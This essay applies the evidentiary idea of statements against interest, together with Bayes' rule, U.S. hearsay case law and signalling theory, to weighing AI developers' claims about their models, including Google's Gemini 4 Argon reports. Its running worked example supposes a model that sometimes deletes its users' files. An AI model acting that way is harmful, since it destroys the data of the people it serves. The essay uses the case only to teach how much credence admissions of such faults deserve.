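# Statements against interest as evidence about AI capabilities

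## Statements against interest and how to weigh them

A statement against interest is a claim that a person or organisation makes despite expecting to lose something if others believe it. For example, a shopkeeper might tell a customer that the cheaper kettle is just as good. Most people find such statements more believable than ordinary sales talk because few people lie to their own disadvantage. American courts admit some second-hand statements as evidence for the same reason.

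Statements against interest matter for artificial intelligence because much of what outsiders know about AI systems comes from the companies that build them. A developer, meaning a company that trains general-purpose AI models, can test a model months before anyone else sees it. Its staff usually know the most about what the model can and cannot do, but they are far from neutral because the company has the model to sell. It would therefore be useful to know how much more credence to give a developer's claim when it hurts the developer than when it helps.

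A self-serving claim is the opposite of a statement against interest, because the source expects to gain if others believe it. For example, when Google launched its model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as "our next era of frontier intelligence" and recommended it for coding, office work and cyber defence. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and Google gains customers if people believe these claims.

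A claim is disinterested when its source expects neither gain nor loss from making it. Cross (2026) reports in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests other companies' models, gave Gemini 4 Argon an overall score several points below those of two models from Anthropic, a rival developer. Testing firms have reputations and customers to consider, so disinterest is a matter of degree, but Artificial Analysis has no competing model of its own.

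In October, Google published a finding that went against its own interest. A heading in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI was not yet making Google's AI research as a whole go much faster. Investors who believe this have a reason to doubt the case for the industry's spending. In August, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had told a conference that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind that spending, as reported by Efrati in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Sekhon also conceded, according to The Next Web, that AI revenues do not sustain the spending.

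Claims like these tend to rest on benchmarks, system cards and independent evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. For example, Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark for autonomous coding. A system card is a report on a model's tests, abilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model, and Google's safety report serves this purpose. An independent evaluation is a test by people outside the company that built the model. Google's report also includes some outside results, in its sections on external safety testing.

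Under these definitions, whether a statement is against interest depends on what the source expects when it speaks. If a company publishes a weak test score without realizing that customers will mind, the statement is not against interest, even if the score later hurts the company, because the company had no fear of loss to deter it from making a false claim. Bad news about a company is also not against interest when the source gains from it, as when a rival of Google points out a weakness in Gemini.

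### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) is a racehorse: if its odds of winning are 7 to 5, it has 7 chances in 12 of winning and 5 in 12 of losing. Someone who thinks a claim 30% likely holds odds of 3 to 7. The rule is then one multiplication:

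posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. When the evidence is a claim, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. A claim that the source is equally likely to make either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's odds.

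Suppose a developer has a new model, and a customer wonders whether it can finish a week-long programming project without help and whether it sometimes deletes its users' files. From experience with earlier models, the customer thinks each has a 30% chance of being true.

The developer boasts that the model can do the week-long project. A developer with such a model would announce it with a probability of, say, 0.9. A developer without one might make the same claim with a probability of perhaps 0.6, since its staff are hopeful, they choose which demonstrations to show, and customers would take months to find out that the claim was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Odds of 3 to 7 become 4.5 to 7, so the customer's probability that the model can do the project rises from 30% to about 39%.

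Now the developer admits that the model sometimes deletes files. Developers do not like to publish such things, so the probability of this admission might be only 0.3 even if the fault is real. If the model has no such fault, a botched test or excessive caution might still produce the admission, but with a probability of only 0.03. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.03, or 10. Odds of 3 to 7 therefore become 30 to 7, and the probability that the fault is real rises from 30% to about 81%.

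Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like this one, 300 delete files, and 90 of their developers admit it. The other 700 do not delete files, but 21 of their developers wrongly report that they do, so 90 of the 111 admissions are true. Developers of the same 1,000 models would make 690 favorable claims about the programming project, of which only 270 would be true. An admission is therefore much better evidence than a favorable claim, though admissions are much rarer.

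The admission's extra weight is its likelihood ratio divided by that of the comparable boast, which is 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7. Because this factor multiplies odds rather than probabilities, the customer ends up only about twice as confident in the admission as in the boast (81% against 39%).

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the rate of false admissions, which honest mistakes alone keep above zero. If developers reported imaginary faults with probability 0.1 instead of 0.03, the admission's ratio would fall to 3, the posterior to 56% and the extra weight to 2. Forensic evidence raises the same problem in court. Experts at NIST, the US government's standards institute, have urged caution about presenting likelihood ratios there, arguing that scientific reasoning does not consistently support the practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal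 Probabilism* (2021) is more permissive. It allows people to rely on common sense and experience where frequencies are missing, and to use a range instead of a single figure. A customer who is sure only that the admission's ratio is between 3 and 10 can still conclude that the fault is more likely than not.

The prior matters as much as the ratio, but people tend to ignore it. An admission with a high ratio can still be probably wrong if the fault was unlikely to begin with. Calling the fault 97% certain because a developer would invent it only 3% of the time is an error known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's illustration, blood from a crime scene matches the defendant, and an unrelated person would match by chance 5% of the time. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, not 95%. Similarly, if the customer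 had started at 1% instead of 30%, the developer's admission would have raised the figure to only about 9%.

Likelihood ratios from several claims can be multiplied only when the claims are independent, given the truth or falsity of what they assert. In a 1964 robbery case in Los Angeles, the prosecution's mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features of a couple, among them a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, and arrived at 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too. Similarly, a developer that repeats one boast in ten interviews has supplied close to one factor of 1.5, rather than ten, which would multiply to about 58.

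### What silence tells

When a source might have spoken but did not, its silence is also evidence. The ratio for silence is the chance of saying nothing if the claim is true, divided by the chance of saying nothing if it is false. Each chance is one minus the corresponding probability of speaking. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, for the boast and 0.7 / 0.97, or about 0.72, for the admission.

| What the developer does | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
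|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts of the ability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Does not boast of it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Admits the fault | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 81% |
| Does not admit it | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 24% |

When a developer habitually boasts about its models, its silence about a capability is more informative than a boast. The boast raised the customer's estimate by nine points, while its absence would have lowered it by twenty. If a developer's launch posts usually list every task its models can manage, a task missing from the list is probably one that the model fails at. For faults, an admission is more informative than silence. A system card that doesn't mention file deletion is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have that fault, since most developers whose models had it would also have left it out.

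Silence is stronger evidence when the source was more likely to speak. Suppose that a firm promise to disclose faults raised the chance that a developer would admit a real one from 0.3 to 0.9. Silence would then cut a 30% probability of a fault to about 4%, provided that the developer keeps its promises, which it may not. On 9 April 2025 Fortune reported that Google's latest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked a key safety report, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Google did release a report, but weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called it "meager". The missing report did not prove that the model had a hidden danger, because the report might simply have been late. A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test and so has nothing to admit.

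### One claim, several audiences

The file-deleting model was an easy case because no ordinary audience rewards a company for losing its customers' files. Claims about what AI can do are usually harder to weigh, since the same claim can help a company with one audience and hurt it with another. A company that calls its model very powerful pleases investors and customers but may alarm regulators. If it says the model cannot do something, it disappoints investors but reassures regulators.

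A high benchmark score can both win customers and bring closer scrutiny. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) write in *Validating Claims About AI* that benchmark claims influence both regulation and investment. They point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify levels of risk.

Their brief also helps identify exactly what is being claimed. It uses the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions of which PhD experts answer only about 65% correctly. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers also claim graduate-level "scientific reasoning", for which the benchmark supplies little evidence. Both claims come from the same source with the same interest, but they deserve different likelihood ratios because outsiders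 can often rerun a benchmark, which makes a false score risky to publish. Since nobody can rerun "reasoning", a developer takes about the same risk in claiming it whether or not the claim is true.

People can disagree about whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which AI progress escapes human control, and Elon Musk said much the same soon after. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) includes both remarks. They are boasts to an investor but may sound like confessions to a voter who fears the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, encountered the same ambiguity in a newsletter, Import AI (2025). He praised Google DeepMind for its honesty about the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their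 makers intend, was puzzled that such statements drew so little attention, and added that some people took them for "galaxy brained marketing", meaning overly clever advertising.

So a reader has to judge interest claim by claim, asking who was listening and when. In its October finding, Google denied a research speed-up, which hurts it somewhat with investors. But the finding appears in the part of the safety report that deals with loss of control over AI, where a large speed-up would count as a danger, so the denial is good news to a regulator. A second audience that welcomes the denial makes Google more likely to issue it, whether or not it is true. If the probability of a denial rose from 0.3 to, say, 0.6 when true and from 0.03 to 0.15 when false, the ratio would drop from 10 to 4. The finding still deserves more credence than the launch post, but less than an admission that no audience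 welcomed.

The date of a statement matters too. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and its parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. The interview does not flatly contradict the October finding. The share of the lab's code changes with about 75% AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A speaker can truthfully stress the first figure to people who hope for self-improving AI and the second to people who worry about it.

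## What courts require of statements against interest

Courts have argued since at least 1844 about which statements harm the interests of the people who made them, and how believable that makes the statements. The argument grows out of the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that someone offers in court to prove that it is true. Suppose a witness testifies that her neighbor Smith told her he had stolen a vase. If a lawyer wants the jury to conclude that Smith stole it, Smith's remark is hearsay, and a judge will normally keep it from the jury.

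In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor listed four dangers of hearsay. The declarant (the source of the statement) may be lying, may have misperceived the event, may remember it badly, or may have been misunderstood. A witness in court can go wrong in the same ways, but the witness is under oath, the jury can watch, and the other side can cross-examine.

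Adverse interest mainly guards against lying. If Smith could go to prison for the theft, he has a reason not to invent it. But he might still be wrong about whose vase he took, or the neighbor might have missed a joke. People probably check their facts before admitting something damaging, so adverse interest may also offer some protection against error, but not against errors the source has no reason to suspect. In the earlier example, the developer sincerely reported a fault that didn't exist because it had botched a test, and its fear of losing customers didn't prevent the mistake.

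### The elements of the federal rule

The hearsay exception in Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) lets American federal juries hear statements against interest. Congress enacted it with the other rules in January 1975, according to the foreword of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024).

The source must be unavailable to testify. Originally, only a dead source qualified. Judges later accepted sources who had left the jurisdiction, and then some who invoked the privilege against self-incrimination. A witness who no longer remembers the subject also counts as unavailable, as the Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, noted. The condition exists because a court would rather question a person than hear a report of what the person once said, and it is unrelated to reliability. It also means that nobody can ask the source why he or she spoke.

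The statement must threaten the source's money or property, weaken the source's legal claim against someone else, or expose the source to civil or criminal liability. Embarrassment alone is not enough under the federal rule. But California and several other states also count a statement that would make its source an object of hatred or ridicule, according to *Declaration Against Penal Interest Recognized as Exception to Hearsay Rule* (1977), a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly.

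Courts judge a source's interest as of the time the source made the statement. In a 1918 Massachusetts murder case, the defendant offered the confession of a man named Ducharme, who had claimed to be the killer while awaiting execution in the state prison. Confessing could not make Ducharme's punishment worse, yet the prosecution did not object. *Declarations Against Penal Interest* (1975), a law review note that collects such cases, finds this surprising. A remark that was harmless when the source made it also fails the test, even if it causes the source trouble later.

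Lawyers have disagreed about what deters a false statement against interest. One theory is that people do not concede a harmful fact, even to themselves, unless it is true. Another is that people avoid creating evidence that could harm them. John Henry Wigmore and Edmund Morgan, two leading scholars of evidence, rejected the second theory because someone chatting with a friend rarely thinks of the remark as evidence. Their objection is weaker when a company publishes a report after its lawyers have read it.

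The rule also requires that a reasonable person in the source's position would have made the statement only if they believed it to be true. Courts use this hypothetical person because a judge cannot know what an absent source was thinking. The test can mislead when the actual source was careless or naive and never noticed that the statement could harm them.

This test depends heavily on context. O'Connor gave the example of a man who says, "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment." Hiding a gun may not be a crime, but the statement is against his interest if it helps the police find a murder weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia imagined a robber who says he lawfully bought a handgun, parked his car outside a bank with the keys in the ignition, and then committed the robbery. His statements about the gun and the car also incriminate him because he goes on to admit the robbery.

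In criminal cases, if the statement exposes its source to criminal liability, corroborating circumstances must also clearly indicate that it is trustworthy. Until 2010, only defendants who offered someone else's confession to clear themselves had to meet this requirement. Since then, prosecutors have had to meet it as well.

### When someone else confesses

For more than a century, most English and American courts refused to count avoiding prison as an interest. The refusal goes back to a dispute over a dukedom. When the Duke of Sussex, a son of King George III, died in 1843, his son claimed the title and had to prove that his parents had married. *The Sussex Peerage Case* (1844) records that an English clergyman named Gunn had performed a ceremony for them in Rome in 1793. Gunn later told his own son about it, though the marriage lacked the royal consent the law required and the admission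 could have exposed him to prosecution. Gunn had died by the time of the case, and the House of Lords refused to consider what he had told his son, holding that only a financial interest counted. The ruling probably made no difference to the claimant, because the judges also advised that the marriage was void without royal consent, wherever it took place.

American courts adopted the distinction, with odd results. A New York judge complained that a court could hear a man's admission that he never owned an Elgin watch, but not his admission that he hit someone over the head with a club. Some judges found ways around the rule. In 1915 the Iowa courts heard the confession of a man who had unbolted a rail and derailed a train, reasoning that he would have owed money for the damage.

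The usual defense of the distinction was a fear of invented confessions. A defendant's friend could swear that some dead man had admitted the crime, and the dead man could not deny it. When Michigan's Supreme Court abandoned the old rule in 1976, it concluded that the rule had lasted because of this fear rather than any doubt about real confessions. With a published document such as a system card, there is no doubt that the source made the statement, so the only question is whether it is true.

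The U.S. Supreme Court's *Donnelly v. United States* (1913) shows how harsh the rule could be. A federal court had sentenced Donnelly to life imprisonment for shooting a Klamath man named Chickasaw in California. Another man, Joe Dick, had reportedly confessed to the shooting just before his own death. Tracks at the scene led toward a camp where Dick was staying, according to Case Briefs Co's *Donnelly v. United States*. The Supreme Court still held that the trial judge was right to keep the confession from the jury. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that no statement is so much against a person's interest as a confession of murder. That is surely true in general, but if Dick knew he was dying, he had little more to fear from a court than Ducharme did. The tracks were perhaps the better reason to take his confession seriously.

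Sixty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a different view in *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973). A jury had convicted Leon Chambers of killing Aaron Liberty, a policeman shot by someone in a crowd. Another man, Gable McDonald, had separately told three friends that he was the killer, and then signed a sworn confession at the office of Chambers's lawyers. A month later he withdrew it, claiming that an acquaintance, Reverend Stokes, had promised him that he would not go to jail and would share in the proceeds when Chambers sued the town of Woodville. The jury heard the sworn confession and the withdrawal, but the trial judge excluded the friends' testimony because Mississippi recognized only statements against financial interest.

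The Supreme Court held that Chambers's trial was unfair, and gave four reasons for thinking McDonald's remarks to his friends reliable. McDonald had spoken spontaneously, to people close to him, soon after the shooting. Other evidence supported what he said: an eyewitness saw him fire, another saw him with a pistol, and he had owned a revolver of the right caliber and bought a replacement three weeks after the shooting. He had nothing to gain from the remarks and risked prosecution by making them. He was also in the courtroom, where the state could have cross-examined him.

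McDonald's sworn confession may be the weakest of his four admissions, although it was the most formal. If Stokes made those promises, McDonald expected money and no punishment, so confessing served his own interests. Nobody had offered him anything for telling his friends. A week after confiding in one of them, Berkley Turner, he urged Turner not to "mess him up".

Mississippi warned the Court about a possible fraud. Suppose the police charge A with a crime. B tells two friends that he committed it, then goes into hiding. The friends repeat his words at A's trial, and the jury acquits A. B then returns and stands trial with an alibi, while A, whom the state cannot try again, announces that he was guilty all along. A second jury acquits B, and nobody has committed perjury. The Court answered that the scheme works only if B is absent from A's trial, and McDonald had been present. But the federal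 exception applies only when the source is unavailable, so that answer does not apply to it, which is one reason to look for support beyond the source's word.

Courts long disagreed about where that support could come from. Some refused to look at independent evidence and considered only the circumstances of the statement, such as its timing and the source's motives. An amendment to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* settled the question for federal courts in December 2024. Judges must now consider the totality of the circumstances and any evidence that supports or undermines the statement. The drafting committee gave the example of evidence that places the confessor near the crime, and it cited *Donnelly* as a case that Congress had meant the corroboration requirement to change. Colorado's test still limits judges to factors intrinsic to the statement, but the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025)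 describes a proposal to broaden it.

In terms of Bayes' rule, McDonald's motives affect the likelihood ratio of his confession, because they affect how readily he would have confessed if innocent. The eyewitness's testimony does not change that ratio, but it would make McDonald's guilt more probable even if he had never confessed. A judge who considers both the circumstances and the outside evidence is therefore partly assessing whether the confession is true, as well as how strongly it counts as evidence.

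### Williamson and the mixed confession

Confessions often mix damaging admissions with remarks that help the person confessing, and AI companies' safety reports sometimes do the same. *Williamson* concerned which parts of a mixed statement a jury may hear.

A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on a highway, searched his rental car with his consent and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris told a federal drug agent, Donald Walton, by telephone that he had collected the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to a man named Fredel Williamson and that he was supposed to leave it in a particular dumpster that night. He repeated most of this in person a few hours later. But when Walton began arranging a delivery under police control, Harris said the story was not true.

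Harris then changed his account and said he had been driving the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who was ahead of him in another rental car. He said Williamson had turned around after the stop, driven past and seen the open trunk, so a staged delivery could not work. Harris said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson. He refused to let Walton record him or to sign a statement. Walton had not promised him a reward, but had promised to tell the prosecutor's office about any cooperation.

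Other evidence also implicated Williamson. The luggage bore his sister's initials, the rental agreement listed him as a driver, and the glove compartment held an envelope addressed to him. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even after the prosecution gave him immunity and the judge held him in contempt. The judge therefore allowed Walton to tell the jury what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

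All nine justices agreed to set aside the appeals court's judgment, but for different reasons. Six of them held that a court must consider each remark in a confession separately and admit only those that are individually against the speaker's interest. O'Connor explained that a damaging admission does not make the remarks around it more credible, because "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris, for example, later said that the parts of his first story that did not incriminate him were false.

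O'Connor thought that some of Harris's remarks would pass this test. By saying that he knew about the cocaine, he gave up his only real defense to a charge of possessing it. But he might reasonably have expected to gain by naming Williamson, because a minor member of a drug conspiracy often gets a shorter sentence than its leader, especially if he helps the police catch the leader. O'Connor wanted the lower courts to go through the confession remark by remark.

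Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of the six, would have excluded all of Harris's statements. The police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum of 12 years in prison, so a denial would hardly have helped him. His admissions added little to what the police already knew, and most of what he said was about Williamson. Ginsburg thought Harris was trying hard to shift the main responsibility to someone else, and that even the parts that seemed to hurt him were part of that effort.

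Justice Anthony Kennedy, with two colleagues, thought the majority's rule too narrow. He pointed out that scholars had long disagreed about remarks that accompany an admission. Wigmore would admit every fact in the same statement. Charles McCormick would admit neutral remarks but exclude self-serving ones. Bernard Jefferson would admit only the damaging fact itself, and Kennedy complained that the majority had in effect adopted this position without any support in the rule's text. Their views differ as follows for a bank robber's confession:

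| Remark | Wigmore | McCormick | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I robbed the bank" | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| "John was with me" | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| "John, not I, shot the teller" | Admit | Exclude | Exclude |

Kennedy largely agreed with McCormick, partly because the rule's drafters had cited McCormick in their notes. He would exclude a neighboring remark if it was too self-serving to be reliable. He would also exclude the entire confession, including the damaging parts, if the source probably had a significant motive to win favorable treatment, as when the government had offered leniency for it. Kennedy worried that the majority's approach could hurt innocent defendants. If a man said, "I robbed the store alone," someone else on trial for the robbery could tell the jury that the man had confessed, but not that he had said he acted alone.

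Ginsburg's opinion fits the facts of Harris's case best of the three. An admission is persuasive only if someone who was lying would have been unlikely to make it. A man in Harris's position would probably have admitted to carrying the cocaine whether or not the rest of his story was true.

### Can candor vouch for its neighbors?

O'Connor's principle is harder to defend when the admission really damaged the source's interests. Richard Friedman, an evidence scholar at the University of Michigan, proposed a different test in *Comments on the Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3)* (2009). He reasoned that the source was inclined enough toward the truth to say something damaging. Given that inclination, he thought a court should admit a neighboring remark if the source probably would not have made it without believing it.

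Suppose, for example, that half of a group of speakers are frank and half are looking for an advantage. If 60% of the frank speakers would make a damaging admission, but only 10% of the others would, then 86% of those who make it are frank, so it is reasonable to give their neutral remarks some extra trust. Now suppose that the police have already found the cocaine, so that 90% of the frank speakers and 80% of the others admit to carrying it. Only 53% of those who admit it are frank, barely more than the original 50%, so the admission gives little reason to trust their neutral remarks more.

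McDonald resembles the people who made the damaging admission. He told one friend that he had shot Liberty and had later disposed of the revolver. The remark about the revolver deserves some credit because McDonald had just risked a murder charge by confessing. Harris's admission earned him no such credit. Even frank sources may shade the truth when doing so helps them, so Friedman's test works better for neutral remarks than for self-serving ones.

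Friedman also objected that the *Williamson* rule depends on grammar. "I went to Joe's house. Sam went, too" is probably two assertions, and a court might exclude the second, while "We went to Joe's house" conveys the same thing but is probably one. He listed state courts in New Hampshire, Kansas, Colorado and elsewhere that had rejected *Williamson*. He added that a later decision, *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), had made *Williamson* unnecessary in cases like Harris's. *Crawford* relied on defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, which would now keep out an accomplice's statement to the police. *Williamson* therefore mostly restricts evidence in other cases, including civil suits, for which the justices had not designed it.

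Friedman's comments mainly criticized the corroboration requirement, which the drafting committee was then proposing to extend to prosecutors. He wanted to abolish it. He thought that "He didn't do it; I did" was usually strong evidence, because few people take the blame for a crime to save someone who is guilty. There are exceptions, such as a prisoner already serving a long sentence for murder or an aged parent protecting a son, but Friedman argued that a prosecutor could easily explain these to a jury. He doubted that the requirement had prevented even one mistaken acquittal, whereas it sometimes kept juries from hearing evidence that might have saved an innocent defendant. He thought the best argument for the requirement, that other evidence should exist if a statement is true, applies to all hearsay, and less to confessions than to most of it, because people tend to commit crimes in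 secret.

The dispute is partly about what "reliable" means. If it means very probably true, a judge has to decide the case before letting the jury hear the evidence. Friedman thought another definition, a statement that a source would almost never make falsely, was coherent but too strict, since trials depend on many weaker kinds of evidence. He defended the exception on the ground that people are far more likely to make a damaging statement when it is true than when it is false, which is a claim about the likelihood ratio. This reasoning also suits readers outside a courtroom, who do not have to either admit or exclude a statement. They can give an uncorroborated admission the weight it deserves and revise their view when other evidence arrives.

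*Do Statements Against Interest Exist?* (Cronan, 2002) criticizes the reliability of the federal exception and proposes reformulating it. The title's question is reasonable, because anyone who speaks voluntarily presumably has some reason to. A person who admits a crime may want sympathy, a lighter sentence or a clear conscience. If any such motive disqualified a statement, there would be no statements against interest. But a source can want relief from guilt and still lose a great deal by confessing, and that motive usually favors a true confession over an invented one. The critique is strongest when a false statement would bring the same hidden benefit as a true one, as with the money that Stokes allegedly promised McDonald.

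### Opposing parties and false confessions

A different rule covers statements by the parties to a lawsuit. Under Rule 801(d)(2), reproduced in a Lewis & Clark Law School class reading, a party's own statement is not hearsay if the other side offers it against that party. The statement need not have been against the party's interest when made, and the party need not be unavailable. If a company boasts that its product is perfectly safe and a customer later sues, the customer can put the boast before the jury. Litigants who quote AI executives can use this rule, so a quotation's appearance in court does not show that it was against the speaker's interest. The rule is usually justified as fair because a party can hardly complain about being unable to cross-examine itself, and it can explain its words in court.

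Prosecutors can use the same rule to introduce a defendant's own confession. Innocent people sometimes confess, even though a confession seems to be the ultimate statement against interest. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that the National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,600 people wrongfully convicted in the United States, 13% of whom had confessed. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to reexamine convictions, found that false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of DNA exonerations, a figure that also includes cases in which a codefendant's confession implicated the exonerated person. In homicide cases, the shares rise to 23% in the registry and 61% among the DNA exonerations.

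The 13% and 30% figures are shares of people whom courts wrongly convicted and later cleared, most of whom never confessed. Calculating the share of confessions that are false would require a count of all confessions. The registry includes about 470 people who falsely confessed (13% of 3,600), but it doesn't count true confessions. It also misses many false ones, because the police may discover a suspect's innocence before trial, an innocent person may plead guilty to a lesser charge that nobody reexamines, and some false confessors are presumably still in prison. Kassin and colleagues conclude that the true rate is unknowable. The figures do show that the threat of many years in prison does not stop every innocent person from confessing.

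Interrogation can do this by reversing the suspect's immediate interest. A confession may lead to decades in prison, but that punishment is distant and may seem avoidable to someone who expects the truth to come out. Continued denial means more hours in the room. Suspects have falsely confessed in order to sleep, make a phone call or go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after lengthy interrogations and immediately retracted their confessions. Juries convicted them anyway, and they were exonerated 13 years later. The Reid technique, the most influential method of interrogation in the United States, aims to make denial more stressful and confession less so. At the Salem witch trials of 1692, confessing was in the long-term interest of the accused as well. Fifty-five of them confessed, while 19 who did not were executed.

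Some people confess falsely without any pressure from the police. In one study that Kassin and colleagues cite, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to the police, and about half of those said they had done so to protect someone else. Others come to believe their own false confessions. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother dying. Interrogators told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test, and he eventually formed a vivid false memory of cutting her throat. By then he was not lying, so his interest in staying out of prison could not prevent the error.

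The drafters of Rule 804(b)(3) foresaw part of this problem. In notes quoted in *United States v. Battiste* (1993), they warned that a person in custody may implicate someone else to curry favor with the authorities, whereas the same statement to an acquaintance would easily qualify. The setting could greatly affect a statement's value as evidence. Suppose a guilty person would confess to a friend with probability 0.1 and an innocent person with probability 0.001, a likelihood ratio of 100. If a long interrogation raised these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.05, guilty people would confess five times as often, but the ratio would fall to 10.

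## What signalling theory predicts

Signalling theory, a branch of economics that took shape in the 1970s, is about how someone with private knowledge can convince people who know less and who understand that the speaker might gain by misleading them. Under the theory, the weakening of confessions under interrogation is one case of a broader rule. Some of its models give a reason to trust damaging claims more than favorable ones, and others give a reason not to.

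### Sacrifice alone proves nothing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that education can help employers find good workers even if it teaches nothing useful. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but can see how much education each has. Counting money, time and effort, a unit of education costs weaker applicants 1 and stronger applicants 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that threshold raises an applicant's wage by 1, but costs a weak applicant 1.5 and a strong one 0.75. Only the strong applicants therefore get the education, and the employer identifies every applicant correctly.

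If education instead costs everyone 1 per unit, the two groups face the same choice at any threshold the employer sets and have no reason to choose differently. For example, if half of the applicants are weak and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is weak, everyone will buy 0.4 units and earn the average wage of 1.5. The employer then learns nothing about who is weak, even though every applicant has made a sacrifice.

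A larger sacrifice doesn't necessarily help either. In the first example, any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes the strong applicants spend more.

A handwritten apology takes more effort than a text message, but the effort makes it more credible only if an insincere person would mind it more than a sincere one. People often leave out this condition and remember Spence's result as a rule that signals are more credible when they are harder to send. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), a study of messages written with AI, summarizes the result this way and uses the apology as its example.

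The same problem arises when a developer admits that its model deletes files. Customers who believe the admission will leave whether or not it is true, so a false admission loses as many sales as a true one. The admission is therefore evidence of the fault only if a developer with the fault gains more by making it than a developer without the fault would. Suppose the admission costs $5 million in sales, but hiding a real fault would lead to lawsuits costing $8 million on average. A developer with the fault saves $3 million by admitting it. A developer without the fault has no lawsuits to avoid and would lose $5 million, so only a developer with the fault would make the admission.

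Suppose, however, that a government agency gives a $9 million contract to any developer that seems candid. The developer without the fault would still lose $5 million in sales by claiming to have it, but would now come out $4 million ahead. The admission would therefore no longer distinguish the two developers. Lost sales deter a false admission only when they exceed its rewards.

### Peacocks and waste

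Biologists have had a similar argument about animals. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of health because it is a burden that a sickly male could not bear. He called this the Handicap Principle and later argued that signals have to be wasteful to be honest. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which the same increase in display harms low-quality males more than high-quality males, and he concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi.

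Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it did not. Grafen's condition, which is close to Spence's, is that the cost must be higher for an animal that exaggerates. If it is, each male does best by investing the amount that suits his condition, and natural selection will favor males that do so efficiently. Penn and Számadó describe an earlier model by Magnus Enquist in which honest signals cost nothing. Two animals compete for food, and each can signal either "strong" or "weak". A weak animal that signals strength will scare off other weak animals, but it may have to fight a strong one. If the likely injuries outweigh the extra food, weak animals do best to signal honestly.

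Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version of this result. In the simpler of their two cases, the payoff to a signaller close to the honest signal works out as

payoff ≈ B + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

Here B is the benefit an honest signaller receives, z is the amount it asks for, and ẑ is the amount the receiver would want to give it. D is what an honest signaller loses or gains from the signal itself. Asking for more than ẑ reduces the payoff as long as ε is positive, so honesty is the best choice. D can be negative, zero or positive without affecting that choice, because it is the same for every value of z.

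Their proof shows that honest signals can require little sacrifice, but not that animals will evolve such signals. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, used computer simulations to compare handicaps with partly honest signals, and found that evolution was far more likely to produce the partly honest ones.

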